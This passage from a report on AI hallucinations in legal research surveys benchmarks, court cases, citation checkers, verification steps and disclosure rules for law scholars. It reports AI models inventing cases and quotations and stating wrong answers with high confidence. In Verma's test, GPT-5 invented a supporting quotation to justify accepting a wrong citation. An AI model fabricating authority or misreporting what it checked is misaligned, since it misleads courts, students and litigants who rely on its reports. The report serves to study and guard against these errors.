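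Most of these models were small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better. The test also shows that a model can be too cautious. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, wrongly picked a holding in only 30% of those passages, but it rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that contained one. The generative models did this in less than 8% of such passages.

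### What a document search adds

Many legal research tools search a database before the model writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool turns the user's question into a search, then gives the model the question and any passages that seem relevant. The model writes an answer with links to the documents. It is less likely to invent cases because it can copy names and citations from those passages.

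Errors can still arise at each step. The search may miss the leading case or return one that a higher court has since overruled. The database may not contain the right judgment, a particular risk for smaller Commonwealth countries. The model may misread the passage, for example by treating the losing side's argument as the court's decision. Even when the passage is clear, the model can answer from what it learned in training instead. Demir reports this problem from *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), an earlier benchmark built with M. Abdullah Canbaz.

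The question can also contain a mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people without lawyers describe a problem using a popular misconception about the law, the model will probably build its answer on that misconception. The paper did not measure this effect, but it is plausible for first-year law students too.

Some companies had advertised their AI legal research tools as free of hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study and the best-known test of these tools, tested that claim using a design registered in advance. Products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest legal publishers, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, the general-purpose chatbot model in the comparison, hallucinated more often. The companies have had more than two years to improve their products since then, so these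 figures are not reliable as current error rates.

Courts still see the problem, though. According to Vaquill, which sells access to US legal texts, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool. The appeal court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Demir reports that in October 2026 another US court dealt with filings whose author had taken statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. These two cases don't show how often such tools fail.

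AI models that specialise in Indian law can also give wrong answers. Sudipto Ghosh founded InLegalLLaMA, a model designed to work with Indian statutes and judgments. He told Pandit and Zaffar (2026, *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*) that systems like his can still produce confident but incorrect answers if nobody verifies them. His admission is more credible because he has a reason to promote his product.

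### Four kinds of error

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls the invented case "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". It treats a citation as sound only if the authority supports the statement for the relevant jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding, so a citation to a real judgment can fail on any of these points.

#### An invented case

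The Supreme Court of India case *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) began with a property dispute in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. In August 2025 a trial court dismissed objections to a report on the property, relying on four judgments that did not exist. One was "Subramani v. M. Natarajan (2013) 14 SCC 95". SCC is a real series of law reports that publishes Supreme Court judgments, so the citation looked normal and binding.

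The High Court realised that AI had generated the judgments, but it only added a word of caution and upheld the ruling. On 27 February 2026, the Supreme Court declared that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct, not merely an error.

#### A real case with an invented quotation

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a 2026 Princeton study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gives an example from a US lawsuit against the video game company Take-Two. The plaintiff cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real US Supreme Court judgment from 1991, for a quotation about courts' power "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The quotation does not appear in the judgment, but the judgment does concern that power, so a reader who skimmed the opening would probably have accepted the citation.

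Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* reports that in September 2025 the Delhi High Court dealt with a citation that named a real case but referred to paragraphs that were not in the official judgment.

A legal filing can still contain false quotations after some have been corrected. In a Louisiana case that The Straits Times describes, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the original decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer US$1,000.

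#### A real case that decides something else

A customs official in the western Indian city of Surat imposed a penalty of just under Rs 425.28 crore (about 4.25 billion rupees) on a man accused of declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The Gujarat High Court upheld the penalty in January 2026. The Supreme Court of India checked each legal authority the official had cited in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India* (2026). Some did not exist or had fake citations, while others were real but did not lay down the rule the official attributed to them. On 2 September 2026, the Court set the penalty aside and sent the matter to a different officer, without deciding whether the man had misdeclared the diamonds.

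The Court did not say what the real cases had decided. Liu and colleagues give a more specific example. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case exists, but it does not address that point.

#### A summary without its qualification

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. This is harder to notice because each sentence may be based on a real judgment.

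In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law. One error concerned a 2018 change to India's law on when courts should order someone to carry out a contract. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that the change did not apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024, which reopened the question. Meta AI, a chatbot available in WhatsApp, did not recognise the recall, treated the matter as settled, and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10.

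The researchers had asked for a "definitive verdict" on every question, so the chatbot was not entirely free to express doubt. The missing qualification also arose after the judgment, while Kant's warning in Hyderabad applies equally to an exception stated in the judgment itself.

#### How common each kind is

Of 3,609 errors that courts have documented, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations, according to an analysis by the company LawDistrict reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The analysis had no separate category for incomplete summaries. Courts find it easiest to detect a case that doesn't exist, so the other errors probably make up a larger share than these figures show.

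AI also invents legislation. In the Indian contract test, the AI search engine Perplexity described a seven-day period for fixing a breach, but the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. In the United States, a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing fabricated excerpts of the state law he was asked to block. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeal court took the case away from the judge in October 2026. A guideline that tells authors to verify "cases" would not cover errors in legislation.

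#### Whether AI can find the errors

Liu and colleagues also tested how well AI can detect these mistakes. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs written before chatbots were common, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. They then gave several models search tools and asked them to find the errors.

OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but fewer than half of its warnings were correct. It found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misrepresented holdings and only 53% of the wrong page references. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, run through the company's coding tool, gave fewer false alarms but found only 63% of the errors. Some of the trouble arose because many judgments in free databases lack page numbers. The weaker models also tended to treat a case as fake if it was missing from CourtListener, a free US database.

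Using two models together can reduce citation errors. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model agreed, the share of wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3% to 12.7%.

Neither experiment tested whether answers left out qualifications. Software can search a judgment for a quotation, but to detect an omission it must identify which parts of the judgment were important enough to include.

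### Error rates in newer models

Liu and colleagues have the clearest evidence on whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

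GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Citing more obscure cases doesn't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least well-known cases of all. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, which the experiment did not include.

These rates are per citation, so the chance of an error somewhere in a document grows with the number of citations. In a dissertation chapter with 20 AI-generated citations, a 1.23% error rate gives about a 22% chance of at least one invented or mismatched case. At 6.57%, the chance is about 74%. These estimates assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The rates also exclude real cases cited for something they don't decide.

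Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lower error rate may not mean less checking. Pandit and Zaffar report that Kant has said from the bench that AI adds to the work of court staff, who must now verify that citations exist.

#### Tests on Indian law

John and colleagues tested three chatbots in early 2026 with 60 invented scenarios, most based on established contract cases. They removed names and places to make it harder for the chatbots to recognise the original cases, and asked for a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score out of 10.

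| Tool | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all of its wrong answers a confidence score of at least 9, so a student could not have used the score to decide which answers to check. Perplexity searches the web before answering but still did worse than ChatGPT. This shows that a web search doesn't guarantee a better answer, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching because the two products use different models.

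All three tools did worst on the ten scenarios about the 2018 amendment, getting 7, 6 and 5 right. John and colleagues suggest that the models' answers reflect the many judgments from before the amendment more than the newer law. This is plausible, and it would matter for any recently reformed area of law, but the evidence is weak. ChatGPT got only one more scenario right on damages (8 out of 10) than on the amendment (7 out of 10).

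Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, found that leading models consistently passed India's multiple-choice legal exams and often matched recent top scorers. The models did less well on long answers from the exam for advocates-on-record, where none beat the best human candidate. The lawyers who graded these answers named the handling of authorities and citations as one of three recurring weaknesses, so a high exam score is not a good reason to trust a model's citations.

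#### People working with AI

How people use these tools also matters, because an error does no harm if the author catches it. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, asked advanced law students to rate work by AI models and by a junior lawyer. The models, from the GPT-4 period, often matched or surpassed the lawyer at drafting and spotting legal issues, but frequently hallucinated in specialised research. The study compared AI working alone with a person working alone, whereas the Hyderabad speech was mostly about students who use AI and submit the result as their own work.

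John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had seen fabricated citations at least occasionally, and 71% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Just over half said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Students who had seen several fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had seen none.

The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. The reverse is also possible, since students who check more will find more fabrications, and some who reported none may have missed them. The students were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right. A law school deciding how much checking to require would get much better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned students to work with or without AI and counted the errors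 in what they submitted.

### Charlotin's database

Charlotin's database had 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, according to Demir, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933, or about 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. That share is higher than LawDistrict's 26% for misrepresented cases, partly because LawDistrict counted individual errors and one filing can contain several.

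The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few decisions where AI use was only alleged. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment.

The total can't show how unreliable AI is, although it is sometimes used that way. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. If lawyers doubled their use of AI and the tools became somewhat more accurate, the number of cases could still go up.

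Many errors also never reach the database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts and opponents miss many hallucinations, judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and the main legal databases don't include most US state trial court decisions. The customs penalty survived an appeal to a High Court, which shows how easily an error can slip through.

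The database is also a poor guide to which countries or tools have the biggest problem. Vaquill counted 1,492 US cases among the 2,184 listed on 10 October. This may be because Americans file many lawsuits and Charlotin and his contributors can easily find the decisions. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 do not identify the AI tool.

It is unclear whether these cases are becoming more common. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports new research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, the tools may have improved, or judges may mention fake citations less often because they are no longer unusual. Charlotin's total is cumulative, so it will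 keep growing even if new cases become less frequent.

For CLEA, the database is most useful as a collection of examples, since it covers court cases and not dissertations or journal articles.

### Whether the warning is still needed

Kant's warning about invented authorities is less pressing than it would have been in 2023. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, later ChatGPT models invented cases much less often than earlier ones, despite a rise in late 2025. Tools that search a legal database reduce the risk further. But a researcher who relies on dozens of citations still has a good chance of including a fake one unless someone checks them all.

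There is less reason to think that newer models have stopped citing real cases for the wrong point. Demir's October 2026 results suggest that at least the cheaper models still tend to choose a similar but wrong holding when the right one is missing. More reasoning might help, although Demir cites earlier research in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at declining to answer. Repeating the test with the most capable models would be useful, since many lawyers and some students can pay for them.

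The evidence on missing qualifications is even weaker. Meta AI failed to recognise a recalled judgment, but one answer from one chatbot can't show whether such omissions are becoming rarer. Even if they are, they could become more dangerous, because an author who hasn't seen an invented case for months may stop reading the judgments that the chatbot summarises.

The problem Kant describes in comparative research depends more on which judgments a model can access than on the model itself. A better model may be more likely to report that it found no judgments from a particular country, but it cannot summarise one that isn't online.

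## Checking and citing each authority

Kant asked researchers to check every authority against its primary source. The check below has seven steps, with the quick ones first so that researchers don't spend time closely reading the wrong case.

1. Find the judgment on the court's own website or a recognised database. For India's Supreme Court this could be the Electronic Supreme Court Reports (e-SCR), a free official service that offered about 34,000 judgments in 2023, according to ThePrint. This step exposes most invented cases, but not a real case cited for the wrong point. A failed search doesn't prove invention either, since the court may not have published the judgment or the author may have mistyped the citation.

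2. Compare the parties' names, the court and the date with the citation. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". That volume and page exist, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A researcher who typed in only the numbers would have found a judgment and might have stopped. Matching details still don't show that the case is relevant.

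3. Open the cited paragraph. This catches references to paragraphs that don't exist or that deal with something else. It can miss a paragraph on the right subject in which the judge is only summarising what one side argued.

4. Compare any quotation word for word. Skimming is not enough, because a false quotation may differ from the original by a word or two. In one of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted, a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". This step misses accurate quotations taken out of context, such as a sentence from a dissenting judge.

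5. Read enough to see what the court decided. That usually means the facts, the question before the court, the reasoning around the cited paragraph and the final order. This is the step that catches a misdescribed holding or a missing qualification, and it depends most on the reader's skill. It can't reveal what happened after the judgment.

6. Look for later changes. A higher court may have reversed the decision, a later case may have overruled it, or the legislature may have changed the law. This step would have caught Meta AI's mistake about the contract judgment that India's Supreme Court recalled in 2024. It can miss a very recent decision, or one that nobody has put online.

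7. Record the check: who did it, when, on which database, and which paragraph supports the statement. A record catches no errors by itself, and a dishonest author can invent one. But it lets a supervisor or editor repeat the check in a few minutes, and naming the supporting paragraph is hard to do without opening the judgment.

The sixth step is the hardest to do for free. Commercial databases mark cases that later courts have overruled, but many researchers have no subscription. Liu and colleagues point out that free US collections such as CourtListener don't show whether a judgment is still good law. Researchers without a subscription can search for later judgments that mention the case, starting with the highest court, but this is slower and less reliable.

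For a statute, the researcher should find the official text, confirm that the cited section exists, and check that the version they are reading was in force on the relevant date.

Authors should also check the citations they found without AI. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on US appeal briefs written before chatbots were common, and it found more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers had made themselves.

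### Asking the chatbot again

Asking a chatbot whether a case is real doesn't replace these checks, because a chatbot that doesn't open the judgment is only generating more text. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT wrote copies of cases it had invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test with scientific references in which ChatGPT, when asked again, returned the same made-up titles with different years and database numbers. An author who noticed only that the titles matched might have taken this for confirmation.

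A link in the answer is also poor evidence that a reference is real. The same paper describes earlier research in which 18% of fabricated references had a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones.

Checking a brief with other chatbots can fail too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon, a managing attorney at the court that decided the appeal, reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that 21 fake quotations still reached the court. The brief had only 23 quotations from cases, according to WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The opposing lawyers didn't notice the fake quotations either, which was partly why the court declined to make the lawyer pay them a penalty.

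Demir found that requiring two models to agree roughly halved the share of wrong citations. But their agreement is not evidence that a particular judgment contains a particular sentence. An AI tool is more useful if it opens the judgment on a recognised database and displays the passage, so that the author can read it.

### Automated citation checkers

Software can already do much of the first two steps. Looking up a case name and number is a simple database task, and a program checks the fortieth citation the same way as the first. Deciding whether a passage supports a statement is harder to automate.

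Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 13 AI models on checking citations, one of them at two levels of reasoning. He took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The alterations ranged from substituting an unrelated case, in the easiest test, to changing only the page number, in the hardest. The models received the passage and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage.

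The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma then tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. The table gives results for four of the models on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
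|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 60% | 13% | 73% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 11% | 68% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 4% | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | 78% | 49% |

The stricter prompt made every model catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Under that prompt, GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, flagged almost half of the sound citations.

The models' explanations were sometimes worse than their answers. In one case, an author had cited a 1993 judgment on Donald Trump's casino bonds for a rule about reading statements in context, and the altered citation pointed to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, claimed that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect, and gave a quotation that does not appear there. It gave explanations of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. An author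 who read only the explanation would wrongly believe that the page supported the claim.

A wrong page number does less harm than a wrong holding, since the case may support the statement a few pages earlier. Some of the altered citations may have been sound by chance, because the legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. Still, the test isolates the skill that matters for the fifth step, because the models had the text and only needed to detect that it didn't support the author's claim.

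Long documents are also harder to check because they can contain so many citations. One brief in Liu and colleagues' collection had more than 1,000. In their experiment, the GPT-5 checker took about 15 actions, such as searches and page views, to review a short excerpt that typically had two citations, and it reached its limit of 30 actions on nearly a third of the excerpts.

#### Real cases that software calls fake

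False alarms matter more if a journal or law school acts on them. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

Scientific publishing has had the same problem. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviewed 75 references that its automated check had flagged as hallucinated, and 8 turned out to be real. An AI model with web search did the reviewing, so that count is approximate. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions with an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed fake references. *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that the organisers reported a significant rate of false positives.

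Screening is useful because peer reviewers miss fabrications. The same paper cites an audit that found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by another conference, NeurIPS, in 2025. But an editor whose software flags a judgment should ask the author for a copy before concluding anything. Kant's objection to convicting a student on a detector's result alone applies equally to a citation checker.

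### What a check of 60 citations involves

Suppose, for illustration, that a dissertation cites 60 authorities and each independently has a 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 60 are sound is 0.98^60, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 70%.

Checking a small sample will probably miss a single false authority. If exactly one of the 60 authorities is false, an examiner who checks 10 at random has about a 17% chance of finding it, and would need to check 54 to have a 90% chance. Even if all 10 are sound, there is still a 64% chance of a false one among the other 50.

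A sample is more likely to catch a careless author. If five of the 60 are false, a random 10 will include at least one of them about 61% of the time. An examiner can reasonably use a sample to decide whether to look further, but a sample isn't enough for an author, who is answerable for all 60.

False citations may cluster if a student used a chatbot for only one chapter or asked it about one obscure topic, so an examiner should check a few citations from every chapter rather than ten from the first.

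The time needed depends mainly on the reading. Assume the following for each authority:

| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Find the judgment and match its details | 2 |
| Open the paragraph and compare the quotation | 3 |
| Read enough to see what the court decided | 10 |
| Look for later changes | 4 |
| Record the check | 1 |

Checking 60 authorities at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours. If many are long constitutional judgments, the total could easily double to 40 hours. Finding the cases and matching their details would take only two hours, so an author in a hurry might stop there.

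Half of the 20 hours goes on reading judgments, so a researcher who read the cases before citing them needs only about ten more. It seems fair that the check takes longest for authors who cite cases they have never read.

People may also overestimate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a survey of scientific researchers in which 87% said they always verify AI-generated citations, yet 42% said they copy reference details without checking them.

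Software could help an author decide which citations to check first. Suppose the dissertation has 59 sound citations and one to the wrong page, and that GPT-5.4 performs as it did on Verma's court opinions. The model would flag about eight of the sound citations and have a 60% chance of flagging the bad one. Reading the flagged ones first is far better than picking 10 at random, but an author who read only those would still have a 40% chance of missing the error.

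### Neutral citations

A uniform way of citing judgments would make the first three steps quicker. Indian lawyers have traditionally cited the law report in which they read a case, so one judgment can have several citations. The Indian Express' *SC will have ‘neutral citation’ system, says CJI Chandrachud* (2023) gives the example of *Kesavananda Bharati*, a landmark constitutional case that is (1973) 4 SCC 225 in one publisher's series and AIR 1973 SC 1461 in another's. A newcomer couldn't tell from the citations alone that they refer to the same judgment.

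In a press note of 23 February, the Supreme Court of India (2023) gave this confusion as a reason for its neutral citation system. It promised a citation for every order and judgment, including those the law reports leave out, and said everyone would have free access to the citations.

The Supreme Court of India (2023) launched the citation system on 6 July with a notice that gave the example 2023INSC1. The first four digits are the year of the decision, INSC stands for India Supreme Court, and the last number is the decision's place in the sequence. *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited v. Union of India*, decided on 5 April 2023, is 2023 INSC 324. The Court's newsletter prints that citation with spaces, while the notice uses none, so a researcher whose search fails with one form can try the other. The Court also requires the citation and a QR code at the top left of the first page.

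The first phase covered decisions from 1 January 2014 onwards. Chandrachud, then Chief Justice, planned to extend the system back to 1950. A researcher may still need a law report citation for an older case, and it is sensible to give both citations where both exist.

Canada already has citations in the shared format that Kant proposed for the Commonwealth. Liu and colleagues cite a Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario decision as 2025 HRTO 2715 at paragraph 37, which gives the year, tribunal, decision number and paragraph.

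The paragraph number may be the most useful of the four. Page numbers depend on who printed the judgment, but if the court numbers the paragraphs itself, paragraph 37 is the same in every copy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the opinions the AI checkers retrieved lacked page numbers or had no usable text.

A shared format would require each court to have its own code, such as INSC for India's Supreme Court, because "SC" could mean the supreme court of many countries. Courts would also have to number the paragraphs in their judgments.

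Neutral citations can't stop AI from inventing cases, and in one respect they make a careless check more dangerous. Their format is even simpler than that of a law report citation, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one. A number higher than the last one the court issued that year is obviously false. But if a court decided 1,000 cases in a year and a chatbot attaches a number between 1 and 1,000 to an invented name, that number belongs to a real judgment. A search for it will succeed, and only comparing the names will reveal the problem.

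The format also does not show whether a judgment supports the author's statement or whether a later court has overruled it. It identifies a judgment but does not provide the text, so even a reader with a correct citation cannot read the judgment if the court has not put it online.

### Judgments missing from the databases

That is the background to Kant's warning about comparative research, though newspaper accounts of the speech don't name the parts of the Commonwealth he meant.

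Canada's law societies run CanLII, a free database with judgments from all Canadian courts. Liu and colleagues describe its coverage as generally complete for cases after 2001, so the Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". It would be unfair to assume that checking is as easy for a researcher whose courts publish little online.

Small island states in the Caribbean and the Pacific are likely to have thinner coverage, because their courts have fewer staff and less money for publishing. This is an inference from their size, and some small countries may do better than much larger ones. Coverage also varies within a country. A database may hold every recent judgment of the highest court but few from trial courts or from before the courts began to publish electronically. Even Canada's coverage is less complete for judgments from before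 2001.

Researchers can use neutral citations to measure the gaps in a database. If a court's last decision of the year is number 400 and a database holds 240 of that year's decisions, the database is 60% complete for that year. For courts that don't number their decisions, researchers would need a count from the registry. CLEA has branches in several regions and could ask its members which courts are online in each country, and from what year. A short list of the answers would help researchers more than a general warning.

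#### How a comparison can go wrong

Suppose a scholar uses an AI tool to find out whether courts in ten Commonwealth countries recognise a certain duty of employers. Courts in six countries recognise it and courts in four reject it, but the database behind the tool covers five of the six and only one of the four. The tool will find that five out of six countries (83%) recognise the duty, although the true figure is 60%. The scholar might describe this as a near consensus. Every judgment in the article would be real, and every citation would pass all seven steps.

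Better coverage would reduce this problem but not remove it. AI research tools usually pass only a limited number of passages to the model. If a database holds 1,000 relevant judgments, 50 of them from small countries, and the tool picks passages from 20 different judgments at random, there is still about a 36% chance that none comes from a small country. A real search ranks passages by relevance, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

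The scholar can guard against this by listing the ten countries before starting and searching for each one separately. If a search returns nothing, the scholar can try the court's own website or ask a law librarian or scholar in that country. The article should then distinguish countries whose courts have rejected the duty from those where the search found no judgment. It could say that "courts in five of the six countries with available judgments recognise the duty", which the evidence supports, rather than make the more striking claim of a Commonwealth consensus.

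## Sorting AI uses and writing the disclosure statement

An author who has checked every authority must still decide what to tell readers about the AI tools they used. Authors and journals can sort AI uses into three groups, much as Kant proposed for coursework: allowed without disclosure, allowed with disclosure, and not allowed.

The table is a starting point for dissertations and journal articles. A teacher may want stricter rules for an early practice essay.

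| Use | Starting point | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No notice | The law and the argument stay the same |
| Finding judgments that the author then reads | Usually no notice | The author knows the case first-hand |
| Translating | Disclose | A small change of wording can change a legal rule |
| Summarising a judgment | Disclose if the article draws on the summary | The tool may leave out a qualification |
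| Suggesting arguments | Disclose | Readers credit the author with the argument |
| Drafting text | Disclose in an article; not allowed in assessed work unless the teacher permits it | An examiner is marking the student's own reasoning |
| Entering confidential material | Not allowed without permission | Disclosure comes too late to protect anyone |

### Uses that are hard to place

Guidelines on legal research shouldn't exempt AI searches altogether, because a search determines what an author never sees. If an article states that no Commonwealth court has ruled on a question, the reader is relying on a search that may have missed several countries. Authors should disclose an AI search whenever a claim depends on what the search failed to find. Searching seems harmless when a scholar finds a case through a chatbot and then reads it, since they know as much about it as if they had found it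 in a textbook. Stanford Law Review's *AI Policy* (2026) therefore doesn't expect authors to disclose help in locating sources.

Summaries can fall into any of the three groups. A student who uses a summary to decide whether to open a judgment, and then reads the judgment, has done little more than search. If the student's description of the case follows the summary, they should disclose the summary even if they checked it, because the tool selected which facts and reasons to include. A student who cites the judgment after reading only the summary has broken the duty to check, even if they disclose using the tool.

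Translation is risky because the author may be unable to spot a mistake. A scholar who writes in Hindi and has a chatbot translate the article into English may not notice that "may" has become "must". With disclosure, the editor knows to look for such slips. Translating a source is riskier still, since a researcher who can't read the original can't check the translation. They need someone who knows the language to confirm the passages they rely on.

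Some readers use AI translations without choosing to. The Supreme Court of India translates its judgments into Indian languages with its own tool, SUVAS. Kant said in October that the Court had published more than 83,000 translations in 18 languages by the previous year, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). A student who reads one of these should cite it as a translation and compare the important passages with the English judgment, even if the student never opened a chatbot.

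Arguments suggested by a chatbot are hard to classify when a student uses it to test a thesis. Suppose the student asks for objections, receives ten, and answers two of them in the article. The student should disclose that those two came from a chatbot, but doesn't need to mention the other eight, because they left no trace in the article. SCRIPTed, a law and technology journal at the University of Edinburgh, bars authors in its *AI Policy* from using AI to replace their own critical analysis, legal reasoning or interpretation. An author who took the thesis itself from a chatbot would probably break this rule, even with full disclosure.

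Language editing can start as spelling correction and end as drafting. A tool asked to "improve" a paragraph might change "the court suggested" to "the court held", which alters the article's account of the law. Statelessness and Citizenship Review's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* lets authors use AI to correct grammar, spelling or formatting if it doesn't alter their meaning or reasoning. This rule is sensible, and it is fair to people writing in a second or third language, who would otherwise have to disclose help that native speakers don't need. To follow it, authors have to compare the text before and after editing, which most word processors can do automatically.

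### When assistance is material

Kant's proposed duty to disclose "material" AI assistance still needs a threshold for what counts as material. The Supreme Court of India's draft Regulations apply a similar word to courts, but not to the people who appear before them.

Regulation 43(1) would require a court to inform the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration that may affect the proceedings. Regulation 43(2) extends this to every use of AI that the draft permits, including legal research and translation. Regulation 43(3) would require a party to disclose AI whenever a tool "is used" to prepare or submit a document.

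Under the draft, a court official who uses AI to correct a few commas doesn't have to tell the parties, because the help was not material. An advocate who does the same would have to sign a declaration, because they have used an AI tool to prepare a document. The draft's definition of AI excludes general-purpose software unless it has AI embedded in it, as most word processors now do. The Chartered Accountants Association in Surat warned that 43(3), read literally, would make virtually every filing in India "AI-assisted", Saima reports.

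The draft may be stricter on courts than this comparison suggests. The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* interprets "materially assist" to mean that litigants will not learn of every use of AI in their case. But 43(3) also requires a declaration of "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process", which has no threshold either. 43(1) may govern what courts tell the parties, while the declaration is only for the court's own records, but the draft doesn't specify who would receive it.

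The forms might have settled this, but the Court put the draft out for comment without them. Annexure I is the declaration that parties and lawyers would sign, and Annexure II is the one for courts. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) asked the Court to include both in the final version. Mishra and colleagues wanted the Court to publish them before finalizing the regulations and allow another round of comments. Another round makes more sense, because the form will largely determine how demanding the duty is. A lawyer can tick a box in a second, but describing each use of AI and how they checked it could take an hour.

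#### A test for students

The Surat accountants proposed that parties disclose AI use only when AI generated the larger part of the content, with exemptions for grammar correction, formatting, search, transcription and translation. This rule is easy to understand, but the amount of text is a poor guide to its importance. Someone writing a 10,000-word article would have to disclose AI use if a chatbot drafted 6,000 words of historical background, but not if it wrote only the 300-word passage containing the central argument.

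Stanford Law Review instead asks whether AI "significantly affected the substance, originality, or reliability" of the submission. This test is better because it concerns AI's effect on the work. But "significantly" is no more precise than "materially", and Stanford's examples probably help authors more than its definition does.

It is easier to set a threshold after deciding what disclosure is for. IRRODL's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a journal on distance learning, says disclosure should let readers understand how AI may have influenced the work. Students could apply that idea by asking two questions about each use:

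1. Would a reader give me credit for something the tool did?
2. If the tool made a mistake here, could the article be wrong or incomplete about the law?

If the answer to either question is yes, the student should disclose the use. The table compares this test with the wording of 43(3) and the accountants' proposal.

| What the author did with AI | "Is used" | Larger part of the content | Two questions |
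|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | Disclose | No notice | No notice |
| Found a judgment, then read it | Disclose | No notice | No notice |
| Searched, then claimed that no court has ruled on the point | Disclose | No notice | Disclose |
| Translated the whole draft | Disclose | No notice | Disclose |
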